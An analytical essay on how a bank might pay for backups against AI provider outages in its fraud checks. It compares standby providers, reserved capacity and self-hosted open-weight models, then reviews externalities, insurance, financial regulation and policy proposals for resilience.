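If each fraud check takes 2,500 tokens of payment history and produces 250 tokens of answer, the bank's 20,000 checks cost $600 a day on either of the first two models, or three cents a check and $219,000 a year. A standby costs almost nothing in tokens, because the bank pays the second provider only for tests and for the hours when it is in use. Reserved capacity costs much more if the provider charges its normal price whether or not the bank uses it. Reserving enough for every check would then cost another $219,000 a year.

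Owning the hardware costs even more. Moonshot based Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Moonshot serves the newer model in a format that uses about half a byte per parameter (*Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), so a model of this size needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has only slightly more than that, which leaves hardly any room for the payments, so the bank needs two servers.

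Such a server cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Two servers would cost $250,000 a year if the purchase price were spread over four years. Electricity adds about $25,000 a year, and an engineer to look after them might cost $250,000, bringing the total to $525,000 a year. If the bank used the servers only during 88 hours of outages, each check would cost about $7.

Renting 16 chips instead would cost about $715,000 a year at the B200 rate CFi.CN reported in June, which was $5.10 an hour per chip, up from $2.63. The chips would also be in someone else's data centre. Anthropic meanwhile cut the price of its top models by a fifth, from $10 and $50. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year, which makes it hard to plan a backup years ahead.

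The bank can recover some of the cost by giving the idle chips interruptible work, such as sorting old documents, or by renting them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some companies already rent out servers. But rented-out servers are a backup only if the bank can take them back immediately.

### The cost of a weaker model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so a bank that wants to run a backup itself has to accept a somewhat weaker open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a model with private weights first scored as high on an index of many tests.

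On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. A bank that fell back on Kimi would be using a model roughly as good as the best one anyone could rent in early September. If the bank's fraud check worked well then, it should also work with Kimi.

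Open models may lag further than this index suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it would handle a bank's payments. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

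The loss also depends on the task. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports 31.5% for Kimi and 65.0% for a commercial rival. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and commercial models can do tasks that take less than eight hours, which is far longer than a fraud check takes.

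Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the business software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as the leading ones on business tasks, citing DevRev's own benchmark. Another executive compared using the most advanced models for ordinary work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". If fraud checks don't need the most advanced models, the bank could use a much smaller open-weight model that runs on a single chip.

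A weaker model can be a good backup even if it would be a poor main system. Suppose the 20,000 doubtful payments include 1,000 frauds of $300 each, and that the main model catches 900 of them and the open-weight model 800. The 100 extra missed frauds would cost the bank $30,000 a day, or about $110,000 a year over 88 hours of outages. If the bank used the weaker model all year, it would save about $164,000 in token charges at Moonshot's prices but lose an extra $11 million to fraud.

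The bank also has to replace its backup from time to time, because a stored model falls another day behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its files on 4 November. Raschka's figure, 29 days later, was 93 days.

### One bank's decision

When no AI model is available, this bank uses simple rules that catch 500 of the 1,000 daily frauds. During an outage, it therefore misses 400 more frauds a day than usual, which costs $120,000 a day, or $5,000 an hour. If the main provider is down 1% of the time, outages cost the bank $438,000 a year.

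The other assumptions are rough but typical of what a bank would have to estimate:

- Switching takes ten minutes, and a tenth of the two AI providers' failures have a common cause.
- A standby costs $150,000 a year, mostly for half an engineer's time to maintain a second set of instructions and tests.
- A second cloud costs $60,000, because the model and its instructions stay the same, and it covers half the outages.
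- The bank's own servers are also down 1% of the time, independently of the AI provider.

| Backup | Yearly cost | Yearly loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider on standby | $150,000 | $372,000 | $222,000 |
| Same model through a second cloud | $60,000 | $209,000 | $149,000 |
| Standby with reserved headroom | $369,000 | $372,000 | $3,000 |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | $525,000 | $310,000 | −$215,000 |

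The ordinary standby is the best option here. Reserving capacity adds nothing, because the calculation assumes that the second provider has spare capacity during a short outage. The bank's own hardware costs more than it saves.

Using two providers side by side avoids about as much loss as keeping one on standby. The bank has twice as many outages to deal with, but each affects only half its payments. If constant attention to both systems requires a full-time engineer instead of a half-time one, this arrangement costs about $125,000 more. A monthly test of the standby would give much of the same assurance for less.

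The standby pays for itself only if the main provider is down more than about 0.4% of the time. In the 90 days to early September 2026, Claude's API was down 0.5% of the time and OpenAI's 0.06%. At OpenAI's rate, outages would cost the bank $26,000 a year, and it would do better to buy no backup.

### A two-week outage

All of this changes if an outage can last two weeks, as it might after a war, a bankruptcy or a government order. The daily loss would grow as criminals discovered that the bank was relying on simple rules. If the daily loss triples after two days, the bank loses $4.6 million to fraud. If 50,000 customers worth $300 each also leave, it loses another $15 million, for a total of $19.6 million.

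The failed provider's other customers would also need a replacement, so an ordinary standby might have room for only half the bank's checks and avoid half the loss. A standby with reserved capacity would handle them all. The second cloud wouldn't help if the AI provider itself had closed. The table includes one such outage every twenty years, on average, in addition to the ordinary ones.

| Backup | Net gain, ordinary outages only | Net gain with a two-week outage every twenty years |
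|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider on standby | $222,000 | $711,000 |
| Same model through a second cloud | $149,000 | $149,000 |
| Standby with reserved headroom | $3,000 | $981,000 |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | −$215,000 | $742,000 |

Reserved headroom moves from barely worthwhile to the best choice, and the bank's own hardware moves from last place to second. No AI provider has been in business long enough for anyone to know how often two-week outages happen, but reserved headroom is worth its extra cost over the cheaper backup if they happen more than about once every 45 years.

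Owning the hardware becomes the best choice if about one in four of these long outages also takes down the second AI provider. A war that destroyed data centres across a region or a government order against all foreign suppliers could disable both providers.

A manager judged on yearly results will probably not choose the headroom, because the bank would pay $219,000 a year for it and not use it in 19 years out of 20.

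### How power grids and airlines do it

Electricity companies have paid for redundancy for decades. Grid operators generally follow the N−1 rule, which requires the system to keep running after losing any single power station or line. Operators in continental Europe together hold 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace the two largest generating units at once. That is less than 1% of peak demand, because each unit supplies only a tiny part of the total. The same rule would be far more expensive for AI, where one provider may have half the market.

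Grids also need enough power stations for the busiest hours of the year. Planners measure this with the reserve margin:

(available capacity − peak demand) / peak demand.

American electricity planners have traditionally aimed for no more than one day with a shortage in ten years, which usually takes a margin of spare capacity of about 15% above peak demand. PJM, the largest US grid operator, held an auction in December 2025 to secure capacity for the year starting in June 2027. It agreed to pay about $333 a day for each megawatt, or $122,000 a year. It still secured a margin of only 14.8%, against a target of 20%. Growing demand from data centres was a large part of the reason.

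Reserves that cover one failure can be too small for two with the same cause. On 9 August 2019, British operators held about 1,000 megawatts of reserve. Lightning struck a power line north of London, and an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station disconnected almost together, along with many small generators. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts. Automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to keep power on for the rest, and their power was back within 45 minutes. Some trains were stuck for hours longer because technicians had to restart them on site.

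When AI providers run out of capacity, they could turn away the least urgent requests, much as the grid cut off some customers to protect the others. But one provider can't replace another as easily as one power station can. A kettle works equally well on power from gas or wind, whereas a fraud check needs new instructions and tests for each model.

Airlines have learned to check whether their own working habits could cause several engines to fail together. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost power in all three engines near Miami because mechanics had left the same oil seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. For twin-engine planes on long flights over water, US rules now limit when airlines can have the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. A bank that uses two AI models could similarly avoid having one team change the instructions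 for both on the same day.

### When the backup causes the failure

The program that switches between the main AI provider and the backup, called a router, can fail too. If the bank sends every payment through a router that is down 0.1% of the time, it loses almost nine hours of service a year, about as much as it loses to all the common causes in the earlier calculation. The bank therefore needs a way to bypass the router, such as a direct connection to the main provider that engineers can turn on.

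Automatic switching can also turn a brief fault into a long one. In October 2018 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lost the link between two of its sites for 43 seconds. Its software automatically moved control of its databases from the US east coast to the west coast. By then each coast held some changes that the other lacked, so GitHub needed more than 24 hours to restore normal service. The Amazon outage of October 2025 also began in a backup system, when two copies of a program overwrote each other's instructions. Amazon ran the copies in separate data centres so that the loss of one would do no harm.

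A fraud check is easier to move to another provider than a database, because each payment is checked separately. But a false alarm could send all the bank's payments to a second provider that isn't ready for them. The bank could let software move the first 5% of payments immediately and have an engineer approve the rest. If waiting for approval adds five minutes to each of the 22 outages, the delay costs about $9,000 a year.

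## Who should pay for redundancy, and do current rules require it?

The bank in the last section chose its backup by comparing the price with its own losses. It left out the losses to shops whose customers couldn't pay, to those shops' suppliers, and to the other banks waiting for its money. Economists call such losses externalities, because they fall on people who had no part in the decision. A firm that ignores them buys too little redundancy, even if it judges its own interests perfectly.

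### The losses a bank doesn't count

Let *C* be the yearly cost of a backup, *A* the yearly loss it saves the bank, and *E* the yearly loss it saves everyone else. The bank buys the backup if *A* is larger than *C*. Society gains from it if *A* + *E* is larger than *C*. A backup that is worth having goes unbought whenever

*A* < *C* < *A* + *E*.

Reserved headroom can fall into this gap. It costs the bank $219,000 a year more than an ordinary standby and saves it an extra $9.8 million in a two-week outage. If such an outage happens once a century on average, *A* is $98,000 a year, so the bank won't buy the headroom. If the outage would also cost shops, suppliers and other banks $50 million, and the headroom would prevent half of that loss, they would save an average of $250,000 a year.

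One correction goes the other way. Of the bank's $9.8 million, $7.5 million comes from keeping customers who would otherwise have moved to its rivals, and the rivals would have gained what the bank lost. That takes $75,000 a year off *E*, leaving $175,000. In thousands of dollars a year, the inequality is

98 < 219 < 273.

Society should want the headroom, but the bank will refuse it unless someone contributes at least $121,000 a year or orders it to buy.

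The $50 million figure is hypothetical, but the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how a real loss was divided. The attack stopped the carmaker's factories for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. Jaguar Land Rover bore a little over half, and its suppliers and the local economy bore most of the rest. The British government then guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company. A firm that expects such a rescue has even less reason to pay for a backup.

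The shops could pool the $121,000, but each would rather leave it to the others. The AI provider could pay if its contracts made it liable for its customers' losses, but cloud providers typically refund part of the bill instead. A 10% refund would give this bank about $1,800 for a month in which a single 3.6-hour outage cost it $18,000. Full liability would give providers a strong reason to build spare capacity, but they would have to charge every customer for it, including those who can easily wait. A rule that binds the bank would be better targeted. The bank would pass the cost on to its customers, many of whom are the shops that the backup protects.

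### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Applies from | Whom it binds | What it asks about backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | January 2025 | Financial firms | Spare IT capacity, continuity plans, exit plans |
| UK operational resilience rules | March 2022 | Banks, insurers and other large financial firms | Keep any outage of an important service within a limit the firm sets |
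| UK critical third parties regime | January 2025 | Suppliers the Treasury designates | Manage risks to critical services, report major incidents |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | October 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | Plan for continuity if an AI supplier fails |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models | Nothing specific |

DORA comes closest to requiring redundancy. Financial firms, apart from the very smallest, must keep spare IT capacity "adequate to ensure business needs". Before signing with a supplier for a critical function, a firm must also consider how easily it could replace that supplier and whether it should use several, but it may still choose just one. "Business needs" are the firm's own needs, so the capacity rule covers *A* but leaves out most of *E*.

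DORA reaches AI providers mainly through their customers' contracts. According to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), those contracts must cover incident notices, disaster recovery, the return of data, audits and the right to terminate. A July 2026 statement by the EU's financial supervisors on the most advanced AI models put no new legal duties on their suppliers. A bank with the right to audit may still see little. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes banks that know little about a supplier's training data or model but remain legally accountable for the results.

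British rules for financial firms come closer to *E*. Each firm must decide how long its customers and the financial system could tolerate an outage of an important service, and then show that it can stay within that limit. But each firm sets its limit alone, and a two-hour loss of card payments is a much smaller problem at one bank than at fifty at once.

The Financial Stability Board published a draft of twelve practices for using AI in June 2026 and the final version in October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final practices cover business continuity and supplier concentration. They are voluntary, and the FSB (2026) said the draft was not meant as an international standard or a response to the newest models. The draft advised firms to stay able to provide an AI-enabled service by hand. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation*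 objects that this ability fades as AI takes over the work, and argues that firms should have to prove they still have it. The Cyber Risk Institute points out that practices for single institutions may not address systemic risks at all. This is the more serious weakness, because many firms can have sound plans that all rely on the same spare capacity.

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that arises from what a powerful model can do, not the risk of a cascade. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The code of practice that most of them follow lists four risks they always have to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but a developer's own outages aren't among the four. Cecchetti and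 colleagues suspect that the Act, which focuses on protecting individuals, doesn't go far enough on dangers to the financial system.

Another part of the Act, which doesn't apply yet, says that high-risk systems should withstand faults and mentions backups as one way to do this. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but fraud detection, the bank's most urgent use of AI, is expressly exempt.

The United States has done less. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to address them. Regulators did propose closer oversight of core providers, the companies whose software keeps banks' accounts (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

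### Has anyone designated an AI provider?

Both the EU and Britain also supervise some suppliers directly. EU supervisors identified the critical ones from the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Their first list has 19 companies, including cloud providers, data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms. They published it on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage, and Cloudflare isn't on it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) notes that some suppliers left off the list arguably meet the criteria.

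In July 2026, Britain's Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to UK financial firms.

Neither list includes a company designated for its AI models. Google and Microsoft also sell models, but the Treasury chose the four because they are the largest cloud suppliers to British finance, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI providers to be designated too. Its chair, Meg Hillier, now says only that a time may come to designate them. A bank therefore buys Claude from a supervised company if it uses Amazon's Bedrock, but not if it buys directly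 from Anthropic. HM Treasury (2024) estimates that adding a company takes about six months from the regulators' recommendation.

Designating an AI provider as critical would bring only limited oversight. EU supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and demand information, but their recommendations don't bind it. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of EU supervisors at about 30 for all 19 designated companies. Neither regime requires a provider to hold spare capacity for a rival's customers, and banks remain responsible for their own fallbacks.

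### Why insurance covers so little

Insurance could partly substitute for regulation, since insurers can charge less to firms that have tested their backups. But insurers cover only a small part of the losses from an outage that hits many firms at once.

In the best-known scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2018, one of the three largest cloud providers goes offline in the United States for three to six days. The estimated loss is $6.9–14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5–2.8 billion, or about a fifth. In an earlier Lloyd's scenario, attackers crash many customers' cloud servers, causing losses of $4.6 billion to $53 billion, with about 15% insured at the top end. These estimates are old and cover clouds rather than AI providers, but the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, with 10–20% of losses insured, suggests that the insured share is still about right.

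Much of the gap in insurance cover comes from policy terms. Cyber policies commonly pay for lost business only after eight to twelve hours, which is longer than the average AI outage. Many also cap what they pay when a supplier fails, or exclude failures of power and telecoms networks. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks. Ordinary war exclusions would probably apply to a drone strike on a data centre.

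Insurers have good reason for this caution. Suppose 1,000 firms each insure against a $1 million loss that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and gets more than twenty in less than one year in 500, so it needs about $20 million on hand. If all the firms depend on one provider whose failure would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, so it needs the full $1 billion on hand.

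Average claims are $10 million a year in both cases. But if investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the premium per firm is about $11,600 in the first case and $90,000 in the second. Few firms would pay $90,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

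A government could take on the worst losses, as the United States did for terrorism after 2001. This would make insurance affordable, but it would also weaken the incentive to buy a backup, unless the government insured only firms whose backups work.

### Further proposals

**Mandatory incident reports** would fill the largest gap in the record of outages, because AI companies seldom say what caused them. EU financial firms already have to report a major incident within a day and explain it later, and similar British rules start in March 2027. Extending the duty to AI providers would cost little. But companies that expect lawsuits will write vague reports if the reports are public, and confidential reports wouldn't help customers choose a provider.

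DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, but a list of contracts can miss a model built into a fraud-detection product. A better register would name the model, the cloud it runs on and how many hours the firm could manage without the model. The Financial Stability Board has suggested similar indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable suppliers are, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FSB Report Provides Guidelines on Monitoring AI Adoption in Financial Industry* (2025). Registers go out of date whenever a provider changes clouds, and a complete one would show an attacker what to target.

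**Stress tests across firms** would check what registers only record. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack on their main databases, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery. Each bank practised only its own recovery, so the exercise couldn't show whether the banks would compete for the same help. A test of AI dependence would need the AI providers to take part, because only they know how much spare capacity they have. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* proposes a cheaper first step, in which firms hold drills with the AI switched off.

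Portability standards make it easier to leave a supplier. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move, and bans switching charges from January 2027. This helps when a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws its service, because a bank then has weeks to move. It does little during a three-hour outage, because no standard can transfer the cut-off score that a bank has tuned to one model.

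**Capital charges** would make dependence more expensive for banks. Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to adjust capital requirements for AI and to make AI providers bear more of the risk. If capital costs the bank in the earlier example 8% a year, an extra requirement of $1.5 million would cost it about $121,000 a year. That would be just enough to change its decision if the requirement were waived for banks with reserved headroom. But the figure depends on an invented value of *E*, and supervisors have no better value to use. Capital would also only cover the bank's losses, not restart the fraud check.

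**Public computing capacity** would let a government run open-weight models for urgent services when commercial ones fail. A reserve of 10,000 chips would cost about $447 million a year at June's rental price and could serve 625 banks that need 16 chips each. That is $715,000 a bank, the same as each would pay to rent its own chips. Sharing a reserve saves money only if its users need it at different times, and in a shared outage they all need it at once. A reserve makes more sense for a short list of services, such as hospitals and benefit payments, with researchers using the chips the rest of the time. Supporters also want protection from decisions made abroad. Raconteur reports that British banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call. Public chips wouldn't have given the banks more access, because Anthropic controls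 the model.

Competition policy could reduce the spare capacity needed, since an evenly divided market requires less of it than an uneven one. But each new provider must pay to train its own model, and regulators can't easily create a competitor that customers want to use. They can more easily block mergers and exclusive deals between AI providers and cloud companies.

### What could go wrong with a mandate

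A standby costs roughly the same for a small bank as for a large one, because most of the money goes on an engineer's time. At $150,000 a year, it adds 2 cents to each check for a bank with 20,000 doubtful payments a day, but more than $2 for a bank with 200. A uniform rule would therefore favour large banks. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks, opposed prescriptive expectations in its response to the draft practices (GFMA, 2026). DORA and the Financial Stability Board both allow lighter duties for small firms, but Eisenbach and colleagues found that interruptions at a group of small banks could also cause a large disruption. One solution is to exempt small banks and put the duty on the software company that serves hundreds of them.

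A second supplier also gives attackers a second target. If each AI provider has a 1% chance a year of leaking the bank's payment histories, using two almost doubles the risk of a leak. The bank can limit this by sending the standby only test data until it is needed, but this makes tests of the standby less realistic. For some tasks, such as summarising medical records, a leak may do more harm than a few hours without AI, and a redundancy mandate based only on the risk of outages would make those customers less safe.

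Regulators could also push firms towards the same backup. Suppose fifty banks rent Anthropic's model and all name OpenAI as their standby, perhaps because a supervisor has already approved it. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if Anthropic fails, all fifty banks will switch to OpenAI at once. If OpenAI has room for only twenty, the other thirty have paid for a backup that doesn't work. Reserved capacity prevents this only if OpenAI adds machines for it instead of promising the same ones to several customers. A supervisor can find the problem by adding up the plans, but this requires a register of each firm's main and backup providers and a figure from OpenAI for how much extra work it could take.
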